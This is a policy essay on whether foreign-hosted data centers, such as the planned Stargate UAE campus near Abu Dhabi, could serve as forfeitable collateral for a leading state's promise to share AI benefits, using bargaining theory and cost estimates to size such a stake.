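# Data centers in partner countries as collateral for promises to share the benefits of AI

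## Why a promise to share AI benefits might need collateral

International AI benefit sharing is the effort to spread the gains from advanced artificial intelligence beyond the countries that develop it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis count the United Nations' AI advisory body and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its advocates. A state that is ahead in AI could promise in good faith to share the benefits, yet nobody might rely on the promise, because by the time the state has to deliver, AI may have made it too strong for anyone to force it to do so. One proposed remedy is for the state to offer data centers in other countries as collateral, which it would lose if it broke its promise.

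The leader is a state that is ahead in AI, together with its companies, and it promises to share the benefits of AI with other states, the beneficiaries. It places part of its compute (the specialized chips that train and run AI systems, and the facilities around them) on the territory of another state, the host, which may or may not be a beneficiary. If the leader fails to deliver (a default), the host seizes the chips for its own use or shuts them down (forfeiture). No government appears to have set up such an arrangement. American companies have made deals for large data centers in the Gulf states, which makes the Gulf the obvious hypothetical case, but no published term found so far makes those sites collateral for a sharing promise.

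### What a leader could promise

A leader can share the inputs to AI, above all computing power, but also datasets, technical training and know-how. It can share access to finished systems, for example by charging less in poorer countries. It can also share money. Clare and colleagues mention companies giving away profits above a threshold, larger aid budgets, and a fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends abroad.

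These forms differ in how easily the leader can go back on them. Chips that it hands over outright stay with the recipient, though they age. The leader can cut off access to a model that runs on its machines in an afternoon, and a share of future profits lasts only as long as the leader keeps paying. Clare and colleagues consider access relatively easy to share and money the most flexible form for recipients, so two of the more attractive forms are also the easiest to withdraw. They also warn that some arrangements could make recipients dependent on the leading states, which could then use that dependence to influence them.

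The promise may matter less than it seems, because open models and falling prices already spread many AI capabilities around the world. If markets spread the benefits on their own, there is little left to guarantee, so the case for collateral depends on the benefits that markets would not spread.

### The commitment problem

In a simple example with two dates, the leader still wants something from the beneficiary at the first date, such as adopting a common safety standard or no longer racing to build a rival system. In this example, doing so would cost the beneficiary $10 billion and be worth $30 billion to the leader, which promises in return a share of its AI income worth $20 billion at the second date. If the leader keeps its promise, each side ends up $10 billion better off.

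At the second date, however, the leader already has what it wanted. Paying would cost it 20, and it loses nothing by refusing if nobody can punish it by then. The beneficiary can foresee this and expects to end up 10 worse off, so it declines, and a bargain that would have suited both sides never happens. This is a commitment problem, in which others disbelieve a promise because its maker will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. The problem can arise even if the leader fully intends to pay, because a leader with no such intention would say the same things.

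Within a country, courts solve most problems of this kind. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained that this right is useful because a firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract. States have no comparable court above them. They rely more on the prospect of future dealings, which can make cheating now not worth it. Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into small consecutive ones so that neither side risks much at a time.

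That support weakens if one party stops needing the others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it acquired a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Other states can punish a broken promise only if they have later opportunities to do so, and they might have none against a state with that advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It also applies to money, since sums that are enormous today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich. A second problem, which they call type shift, is that governments change and the people in them change their minds, perhaps more so once dominance is within reach.

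How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such dominance is, and Patell and Guest stress that it may be impossible. They also observe that a rival needs less reassurance if it thinks American dominance is merely possible or expects it to be temporary. The same should hold for a beneficiary, which needs only a guarantee good enough to make the bargain worthwhile.

Spending heavily at the outset, on a large gift for instance, does not prove a leader's good faith in the game that Patell and Guest analyse, which concerns war and not income. An aggressive state would willingly spend as much, because it has more to gain from winning trust and then abusing it, and money already spent would not affect its later choice. A loss that the leader suffers only if it breaks its word can change that choice. In the example above, the leader does better by paying if it would lose an asset it values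 at more than 20 on default.

### Hostages

The older literature on bargaining calls such an asset a hostage. Schelling notes that states once exchanged hostages to secure their agreements, and he discusses other ways to remove the temptation to cheat. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless.

Schelling also describes how these devices can fail. In one example, a man who wants to buy a house bets a third party 5,000 dollars that he will pay no more than 16,000 for it. This commits him to that limit, but the seller can undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release him. A stake therefore works only if its holder refuses such side deals, and the same weakness would arise if the leader could pay the host not to seize the chips. The opening chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which Schelling reprinted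 the essay, adds that a threat deters only if it comes with an implied promise to spare those who comply. If the leader expects the host to seize the chips in any case, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to keep its promise.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to business contracts. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguished threats, which belong to rivalry, from commitments, which support exchange, and called the study of commitments arguably the more fundamental. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) develops the hostage idea in a model where a producer must pay for special equipment before the buyer decides whether to take the goods. If the buyer cancels, the equipment is worthless.

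Suppose the equipment costs 10, supplying the goods costs a further 30, and the goods are equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer. Without a hostage, the producer must charge 50 to break even, because it bears the loss on the equipment whenever the buyer cancels. The buyer then cancels whenever the goods prove to be worth less than 50, even if they are worth more than the 30 it would still cost to supply them. If the buyer posts a bond of 10 as a hostage, which the producer keeps on cancellation, the break-even price falls to 40. Cancelling now costs the buyer 10, so it cancels only when the goods are worth less than the remaining supply cost of 30.

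Suppose instead that the buyer posts something it values at 10 but that is worth nothing to the producer. Cancelling hurts the buyer just as much, but the producer gets no compensation, so the price falls only to about 45.5. In this model, the best hostage is one the producer values as much as the buyer does, which makes money seem ideal.

This conflicts with Williamson's perhaps better-known lesson about hostages, that the best hostage is valuable to the giver and of little use to the holder. He gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally, must give one as a hostage, and does better to send the ugly one. But Williamson limits that advice to cases where the hostage serves only to distinguish reliable partners from unreliable ones. A holder who would lose from a default also wants compensation. Using money as the hostage creates other problems, because the holder values it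 and so has a motive to contrive a breach and keep it, exaggerate what it has invested, or haggle over whatever the contract left open.

For data centers, this means distinguishing the leader's loss from forfeiture, which deters it from breaking its promise, from the capture value, which is what the seized chips are worth to the host as compensation. Shutdown is like a hostage of little use to its holder, because it can hurt the leader badly while giving the host nothing it would want. Seizure compensates the host but also tempts it to take the chips even if the leader keeps its promise. Schelling's treatment of threats nevertheless offers an argument for seizure. A threat carries little weight if the party making it would have no reason to carry it out, and a host that earns money from a data center may not want to switch it off. The prospect of keeping the chips gives the host one reason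 to act.

### Compute in escrow

Patell and Guest propose a modern version of the hostage. The United States would place resources in escrow, where an independent third party would hold them, and would forfeit them if it broke certain commitments. The resources could be money, but it is hard to decide when to return it. If the escrow pays out on a fixed day, or when AI reaches an agreed level of capability, a state with bad intentions can wait, collect its money and then break its commitments. If the money is never returned, the leading state loses it whether or not it keeps its commitments, so it loses nothing more by breaking them.

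The proposed solution is an asset that can stay in escrow indefinitely while its owner keeps using it. Compute fits this description because of how data centers work. A data center contains many thousands of specialized chips, which a fast internal network connects so that they can work on one task. The chips draw electricity on an industrial scale and need cooling. External network links connect them to operators and users, who may be on another continent. The leader can therefore train new models or run existing ones (inference) on chips in a foreign country. The host controls the land and usually has some control over the power supply.

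Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are files, so the leader can keep copies at home. Losing the copy abroad would not deprive it of the model, although a host that obtained usable weights might gain a great deal. In a forfeiture, the leader would mainly lose computing capacity.

Under this proposal, the United States would place a significant number of AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement needs no return date, and the United States would give up far less in the meantime than it would by locking away cash of the same value. Giving up less matters politically, because a government has to agree to the arrangement before it can reassure anybody.

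Patell and Guest class escrow among their speculative mechanisms and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a limit on its sovereignty today. They leave open how much compute would be enough to deter a broken promise without being politically impossible. They also note that a sufficiently powerful leader might take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host at the moment it broke its promise, before the host could destroy the chips.

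### From restraint to sharing

Patell and Guest have in mind a promise not to threaten the survival of other states. That promise does not cover sharing income, models or chips, so applying their mechanism to benefit sharing extends it and needs its own justification.

Collateral should in some ways work more easily for a promise to share than for a promise of restraint. A state that breaks a promise of restraint could gain dominance over its rivals, and it is hard to think of collateral worth more than that. A state that breaks a promise to share keeps what it would have paid out. That sum may be very large, and it will grow if AI income grows, but negotiators could estimate and match it. Sharing also takes place over many years, so a host could answer one missed payment by taking a small part of the collateral, as in Schelling's small consecutive bargains, whereas an attack on another state's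 existence leaves little room for a graduated response.

In another respect, a promise to share benefits is harder to enforce than a promise not to attack. Everyone would notice an attack, but a leader may gradually share less than it promised, for example by providing a slower model or counting its costs generously. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", a promise whose fulfilment nobody can measure. He concludes that such bargains need an observable quantity and a somewhat arbitrary line. A sum of money due on a given day meets that requirement better than access to "advanced" systems does. Also, if the beneficiaries are poor countries and the host is a rich one, the host loses nothing when the leader defaults, and it might not sacrifice a profitable relationship on their behalf.

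Whether collateral could support a sharing promise thus turns on particulars, which the published terms of the Gulf deals help to make concrete. Anyone judging an arrangement of this kind would have to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much does the leader stand to lose by forfeiture, compared with what it gains by default?
2. Who should hold the data centers, and would that host act when the time came?
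3. What could the host actually seize or shut down, and what could the leader disable from a distance?
4. How long would the chips keep enough of their value to deter a default?
5. Could the leader retake the site, or could someone else attack it?
6. What terms should settle when a default has occurred, how much the host may then take, and when the leader must add to the collateral or may withdraw it?

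## What the American data center deals in the Gulf provide

### The campus and Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data center campus near Abu Dhabi that could draw up to 5 gigawatts of electric power. At full load, it would increase the UAE's current electricity use by about a quarter, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

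Only the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, has so far moved beyond the planning stage. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The cluster is named after Stargate, the joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Emirati project "our first international Stargate" in a post reported by The National (2025). G42 is close to the Emirati state because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company.

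Under a preliminary agreement from the same month, the UAE could have imported 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. That quota apparently never became a published commitment. In return for the technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Since the attacks, the plan has been revised, and its later phases may now go to several smaller sites.

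Saudi Arabia's deals run through Humain, a state-backed AI company that announced 600,000 chips over three years. By the end of 2025, the Commerce Department had approved up to 35,000 for it. Humain received at least some of these that December, and Saudi government services reportedly use them, but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the company's plans to build more as short on specifics. Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* reports that on 23 November 2026 the United States approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers there.

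### Licences and progress by December 2026

For the first year, export licenses limited the Emirati project more than money did. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42, the same number as for Humain. That many chips would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts, half the capacity of Stargate UAE's 200-megawatt first stage. The department attached security and reporting requirements, and reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. Just Security reports that by July 2026 G42 had received no more than a "first batch" of unstated size.

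That month the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved recipients. The list covers Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, says the exemption applies only if every final recipient and user of the chips is on the list. Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. Restrictions on military and weapons uses apply to all recipients.

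G42 and Core42 can stay on the list past 6 April 2027 only if they become American companies by then or obtain fresh approval. Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what becoming an American company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake, or a separate board for the most sensitive parts of the business as possibilities, and reports that export control specialists had never seen such a clause before. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

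The July exemption also removed the limits on remote use by Chinese companies, because the department had written those limits into the licences that G42 no longer needed. A later rule restores some of that control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the rule to 19 November 2026 and confirms that the UAE licence requirement and its list of exempt recipients remain. Under the new rule, suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the requirement can apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. A host that seized chips and rented them to a Chinese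 company would therefore breach American rules, even if its agreement with the leader allowed the rental.

No public report appears to confirm that any part of Stargate UAE was running by early December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of AI data centers, listed its capacity as zero on 18 November. Epoch AI projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028, but these dates are informed guesses. The latest satellite image it used is from November 2025 and shows two partly complete buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing the two buildings with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. G42 has told Reuters that work is going to plan.

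### What the cluster costs and who owns it

Reuters puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion, but the UAE's AI minister has given a similar figure for the larger campus. Epoch AI projects that the first gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, and at that rate the whole campus would cost about $190 billion. A figure near $30 billion is therefore much more plausible for the cluster than for the campus, unless the minister meant only part of the campus, such as its land and buildings.

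Neither figure came with a breakdown, but $30 billion for 1 gigawatt very probably includes the chips, since it would be an unusually high price for the buildings alone. If 35,000 chips use 100 megawatts, a gigawatt data center needs about 350,000. The Commerce Department valued the Qatari deal, apparently for all 300,000 chips, at tens of billions of dollars. If that means at least $20 billion, the chips for Stargate UAE would cost at least $23 billion at the same price per chip. That would leave up to $7 billion of Reuters' figure, or up to $15 billion of Epoch AI's, for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. This estimate is rough because later chips will differ in price and power use.

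A data center's value as collateral depends heavily on who paid for the chips. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If so, and the UAE shut OpenAI out, OpenAI would lose the use of the chips and perhaps some prepaid rent, but not $20 billion of its own hardware. The UAE would gain only the freedom to use the chips for something else, because an Emirati company would already have bought them.

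Chips that American companies own on foreign soil come closer to the hostage that Patell and Guest describe. The Qatari approval provides for up to 200,000 of these chips, and the preliminary Emirati quota would have allowed 400,000 a year. G42's own chips could also become American-owned if American investors bought most of the company to satisfy the Commerce Department. That would transfer hardware from the host's side to the leader's, but the leader's side would also own more of the company that runs the site, which might make forfeiture harder.

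The UAE is also spending its own money on electricity. Two state-backed utilities are building a $980 million, 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant specifically to supply data centers. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project is due to deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027. If the data centers closed, the gas plant in particular would lose the customers it was built for. The host is therefore in the position of the producer in Williamson's model, and a shutdown would cost it something too.

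### How much American compute stands in the Gulf

The hosted share is the fraction of the leader's total compute located in host countries. For Stargate UAE, it was zero at the last confirmed count, and it will be about 1 percent if the first 200 megawatts open on time.

In July 2026 Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other overheads. Two hundred megawatts is 1.3 percent of that. As an estimate of the share of American capacity, this figure is pushed a little too low by the inclusion of some sites outside the United States, but too high by the omission of many American sites.

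Counting chips instead of power gives almost the same answer. Epoch AI expects the first stage to have as much computing power as 253,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so the first stage would equal 1.3 percent of that total. Neither estimate counts the chips that American cloud companies already run elsewhere in the Gulf, for which there is no good public figure.

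The full gigawatt would be about 6 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI tracked in July 2026. By 2028, when it might be ready, the share will be smaller because American capacity is also growing. One Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, should reach 2 gigawatts by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The Gulf's share will rise much above a few percent only if the Gulf builds faster than the United States.

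### Why the parties want the data centers

The campus is part of the UAE's move away from oil, and it gives Emirati companies access to American chips. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. This suggests that much of the cluster may serve local customers. If so, OpenAI would lose its business in the Gulf if the cluster were shut down, but its research might hardly slow.

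OpenAI emphasises chips and energy. Rod Solaimani, who leads its policy work in the region, told the Emirati state news agency, WAM, that talks began in 2023 over whether there would be enough of both and which countries could put AI to use for their people. *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) also quotes him describing the company's mission as "to distribute its benefits as widely as possible".

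The Gulf had an advantage in energy and speed before the war with Iran. Just Security cites a model in which the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, against two years in the United States. In the same model, returns are lower in the UAE than in the United States if there is a six-month delay, construction costs are 10 percent higher (excluding computing equipment), and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment a year. A leader that wanted to post collateral might accept those lower returns, but a company would have little reason to build there.

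The American government gives mainly strategic reasons. In the July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the Commerce Department cites military cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's efforts to stop sensitive technology from reaching others. Keeping China out was part of the bargain from the start. Just Security doubts that the United States got much for the July concession. It found no new Emirati commitments on security and no visible concessions over China or Russia, and it suggests that financial ties between the Trump family and G42's royal owner may have helped bring the concession about.

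None of these reasons involves securing an American promise. The deals include no published American promise to share the benefits of AI, and no published term gives the UAE a right to seize or shut down the data centers if the United States fails to share them. Solaimani's remark is the closest thing to such a promise, but it is a company's statement of purpose and specifies no recipient, amount or date, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it. The UAE does get two of the things that Clare and colleagues count as benefits, computing power and access to models, but it gets them largely as a paying customer, and other countries have no claim on them.

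### The leverage of the host

A host might gain leverage over the leader even if no contract provides for it. Writers in Just Security and Lawfare made this point about the Gulf deals in 2025, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) develops it. Brookings argues that if a significant part of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts could acquire "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute. The leverage would be hard to undo because moving data centers is expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it considers such extreme concentration of data centers unlikely.

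Brookings treats this leverage as a danger to the United States, but a beneficiary would see it as a reason to believe an American promise. Both views hold only if the foreign sites are important and slow to replace, and Stargate UAE currently does not meet that condition. About 1 percent of American compute is at stake, so the United States could probably absorb the loss, although it would hurt OpenAI more than the country.

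Leverage without agreed terms is also a poor substitute for collateral. A host could use it in disputes over oil prices, arms sales or anything else it cared about, so the leader would not know what it had to do to keep its data centers safe. By Schelling's reasoning about threats, the risk of losing them would not deter the leader from breaking its promises.

### Gulf money in the United States

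The UAE's investments in the United States can secure its promises to the United States, such as its promise to keep chips away from China, because those assets are within reach of American courts and sanctions. They do not secure American promises to the UAE.

The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to EnterpriseAM, which is about 37 times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. In its July rule, the Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment at over $1 trillion, without separating what the UAE has already invested from what it has promised. The distinction matters because the UAE has some influence through money it can still withhold, while the United States could freeze money already invested in American factories or data centers.

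Suppose the leader owes the host $20 billion and has data centers on the host's territory that it values at $38 billion. The threat of losing them should alone be enough to make the leader pay. Now suppose the host also has $100 billion invested in the leader's country. If the leader defaults and the host seizes the data centers, the leader can freeze the $100 billion in response. The host may foresee this and not seize them, so its investments can stop the collateral from deterring default, at least if the leader is free to retaliate.

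A host with $100 billion at risk also has good reason not to contrive the kind of breach that worried Williamson. An exchange of hostages could therefore make the leader more willing to build abroad. But the exchange would need a rule protecting the host's investments after a justified forfeiture, and nothing published about the Gulf deals contains one.

Part of the Gulf's money may go into AI companies. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds from the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits, so a stake would give the UAE some of the income from AI even if no one had promised to share it. But the shares would be in an American company, and the United States could restrict or confiscate them if it no longer needed Emirati money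 or goodwill.

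## Setting how much the leader must stand to lose

The threat of losing a data center deters a leader only if the leader would lose more than it would gain by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest derive this condition from a small game about promises of restraint. The same game, with different numbers, also applies to a promise to share income.

### The game

At the start, the leader is randomly assigned to be restrained or aggressive, and only the leader learns which. The leader then chooses an amount, m, to put at stake. The other state sees m and decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If it doesn't, the leader acquires a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the other state.

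If the leader leaves its advantage unused, both sides get zero, and the other payoffs are measured relative to that outcome. If the leader uses its advantage, the other state loses V_B, which is more than c, and the leader loses m. An aggressive leader also gains V_D, the value it puts on dominance, while a restrained leader gains nothing from dominance.

We solve the game backward from the last step. A restrained leader gets zero if it keeps its promise and loses m if it breaks it, so it keeps it. An aggressive leader also gets zero for keeping its promise but gets V_D minus m for breaking it, so it keeps it only if m is at least V_D. The other state can work this out, so it has no reason to attack if the stake is that large. Both kinds of leader prefer posting the stake to fighting a war, so if m is at least V_D, both post it and keep the promise.

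The earlier bargain, in which the leader promised $20 billion in return for a concession, fits this pattern, with refusal in the role of war. Refusal leaves each side $10 billion worse off than a kept promise would, so c is 10. A default saves the leader $20 billion and costs the beneficiary the same amount, so V_D and V_B are both 20, and m must be at least 20.

Patell and Guest class escrow as a "reducible cost", which is Quek's (2020) term in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* for a cost that a state incurs at the outset and can recover by doing as it said. In their escrow model, the leader loses m even if the other state attacks first. Data centers abroad differ slightly, because the leader keeps using them and would normally keep them if the beneficiary rejected the bargain. This makes them closer to "tying hands", where a state loses something only if it breaks its word. Patell and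 Guest also solve the tying-hands game and find the same threshold.

### What the collateral reveals about the leader

An aggressive leader would post the collateral as willingly as a restrained one. If it refused, it would face a war. If it agreed, it could always keep its promise and lose nothing. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a paper on how states show that they are willing to fight, gives the usual rule that, without a prior commitment, a signal must be costly enough to discourage imitation. But an aggressive leader is hard to discourage, since peace gives it the chance to dominate.

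The beneficiary therefore learns nothing about the leader's intentions when the leader posts collateral. It doesn't need to know them if m is at least V_D, but if m is smaller, it must guess what kind of leader it faces.

In one narrow exception, posting the collateral reveals the leader's type. Suppose an aggressive leader would lose r by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that a rival will catch up. If r is at least c, and m is at least V_D plus c, the aggressive leader prefers an immediate war to posting the collateral, so only a restrained leader posts it.

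In the $20 billion bargain, this could happen if the leader thought that sharing would do it $15 billion of damage by strengthening a competitor. With collateral of $30 billion, keeping the promise would leave it $15 billion worse off. Defaulting would leave it $10 billion worse off, because it would save $20 billion and lose $30 billion. Turning the bargain down would also leave it $10 billion worse off, so it has no reason to accept. The extra $10 billion of collateral would screen out such a leader, but only because it dislikes sharing more than it wants the bargain.

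Observers may take a stake as a sign of good intentions even when it is too small to matter. In experiments, Quek found that sunk costs, tied hands and future fixed costs made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low. If the result for reducible costs also holds for governments, a small amount of collateral could lead partners to trust the leader more than they should.

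### Changes of leadership

The analysis so far assumes that the leader that makes the promise also decides whether to keep it. Patell and Guest relax this assumption by letting a restrained leader turn aggressive with probability p before the last step. The beneficiary then expects to lose p times V_B if it trusts the promise and c if it refuses, so it accepts only if p is at most c/V_B. In the $20 billion bargain, that limit is one half. A beneficiary that would lose $100 billion if the leader defaulted and $10 billion if it refused the promise could accept at most a 10 percent chance of the leader turning aggressive.

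This result assumes that a leader who turns aggressive will break the promise. But the earlier result implies that even an aggressive leader will keep it if m is at least V_D. A change of leadership is therefore dangerous only if the new leader's gain from default exceeds the collateral, and p should be the probability that it does.

Negotiators can reduce p by setting the collateral high enough to deter a successor who would gain more from stopping payment than the present government would. A president who had campaigned against payments to foreigners might value stopping the $20 billion payment at $30 billion, counting the political benefit. Collateral worth $30 billion would keep that president paying too.

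The risk grows with the length of the promise. Suppose that each American presidential election has a 10 percent chance of producing a government that would break the promise despite the collateral. Over seven elections, the chance of getting at least one such government is 52 percent, which is above the limit in the $20 billion bargain. A promise that runs for decades therefore needs a wider margin than one that ends within a single term.

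### The chance of forfeiture

In the game, a leader that breaks its promise loses m for certain. A real host might hesitate, or might find that the leader had already made the chips useless. If the leader puts the chance of forfeiture at q, it expects to lose q times m, and the condition becomes:

q × m ≥ V_D

The value of q depends most on who holds the data centers. The leader acts on its own estimate of q, so a host that is determined but looks timid deters it very little.

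A host might also seize the data centers of a leader that had kept its promise. If the leader puts the chance of this at w, it expects to lose some collateral even if it keeps its promise, so only the additional expected loss from defaulting, (q − w) × m, deters default. With q at 50 percent and w at 10 percent, $20 billion of collateral deters default only if the leader would gain less than $8 billion by defaulting. This formula quantifies Schelling's point about sparing those who comply.

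The condition must hold when the leader is tempted to break its promise, which may be years after the signing. By then the chips will have lost value, and a promised share of AI income may cost far more to honour.

### Measuring the loss

One can measure m by the cost of replacing the data centers, by the output the leader would lose, or by how far the loss would set the leader back, and these measures give very different results.

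Replacement cost is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts it at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads use power too, so the cost per gigawatt of total power is lower, typically about $30 billion. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein, a broker, estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion.

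More recent figures are closer to Nvidia's, and the $30 billion figure now looks low. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion, including land, power and buildings (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*). Nvidia sells much of the hardware, so Huang has an interest in presenting high spending as normal. But *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of company filings, puts the cost of a site that the developer IREN is building for Microsoft at $43 million to $45 million per megawatt, or about $44 billion per gigawatt.

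Only property that belongs to the leader's side counts towards m, which probably rules out the chips at Stargate UAE. Who on that side would bear the loss also matters, because a government could save public money by defaulting while a private company lost its data centers. If the government cared little about the company, only part of m would deter it.

Estimates of lost output vary even more. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity and $2 billion of revenue in 2023, and 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. OpenAI projected 1.9 gigawatts and over $20 billion for 2025. Each year's figures work out to about $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang claims $40 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimate $100 billion for inference.

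Part of the spread in prices comes from contract length. Cape Fear Advisors found prices of about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on contracts of five years or more. A leader that suddenly lost a site would have to rent replacements at short notice, so the short-term price is the better guide to its losses in the first months. The long-term price is the better guide if the leader had arranged other capacity before the forfeiture.

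The cost of a data center gives a rough lower limit on what the leader would lose by forfeiting it. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of server capacity in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts only three years. Companies would not keep building unless they expected to earn at least that much. The leader would save some running costs after a forfeiture, but not much. Power, for example, costs about $0.6 billion a year at the electricity price and usage that Epoch AI assumes.

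A leader that rebuilds a data center loses the cost of the new site plus the output it misses until the site opens. If the site costs $30 billion, takes two years to build and would have produced $10 billion of output a year, the loss is $50 billion. Adding a data center's price to all the output it would ever have produced would count much of that output twice, because the price already reflects the output that buyers expect.

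Two years is within the range that Epoch AI found for large American sites, which took, or should take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a full gigawatt. Nvidia says its new prefabricated units can cut deployment from six months to as little as 14 days. That applies only to sites that are already prepared, so the units do little to shorten the wait for buildings and power.

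A leader with many other data centers could make up for the loss much sooner. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to KSAT's *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled each year. A leader growing at that rate would recover from losing 1 percent of its compute in about three days, and from losing a quarter of it in about three months.

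Losing three months could be decisive if a rival is close behind, but a leader with a secure lead might hardly notice. The threat of losing time therefore deters best before the leader becomes dominant, which is also when the beneficiary needs collateral least. Replacement cost is the safer basis for setting the size of a stake, because both sides can check it against market prices and it varies much less than the estimates of output.

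### An illustration

Suppose the leader promises to pay $10 billion a year forever. Future payments are worth less than payments today, and at a discount rate of 5 percent the whole stream is worth $10 billion divided by 0.05, or $200 billion. The leader gains that amount if it defaults at the outset. If it loses $30 billion for each gigawatt forfeited, and forfeiture is certain, it must post about 6.7 gigawatts as collateral. If the chance of forfeiture is one half, it must post twice as much.

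The table shows the gigawatts needed to secure the same promise under other assumptions.

| Leader's loss per gigawatt | Forfeiture certain | Chance of one half | Chance of one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion: replacement cost only | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| $50 billion: replacement cost plus two years' output at $10 billion a year | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| $10 billion: one year's output, if the host owns the chips | 20 | 40 | 80 |

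Even 6.7 gigawatts is more than the whole campus planned near Abu Dhabi would draw. Total power is about 1.3 times server power, so 6.7 gigawatts would support about 5.1 gigawatts of servers, a third of the capacity that Epoch AI tracked in July 2026.

Stargate UAE could secure a more modest promise. If American companies owned the full gigawatt and forfeiture were certain, its $30 billion of collateral could secure $1.5 billion a year forever. The first 200 megawatts could secure $300 million a year.

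The amount of collateral needed also depends on the terms of the promise. If the leader promised $10 billion a year for only ten years, the payments would be worth about $77 billion in present value, and 2.6 gigawatts of data centers would cover them. The leader might also receive something in return each year, such as the beneficiaries' adherence to a common safety standard. If that were worth $6 billion a year to the leader, and the beneficiaries would stop providing it if the leader defaulted, the leader would gain only $4 billion a year by not paying. The permanent promise would then need 2.7 gigawatts as collateral.

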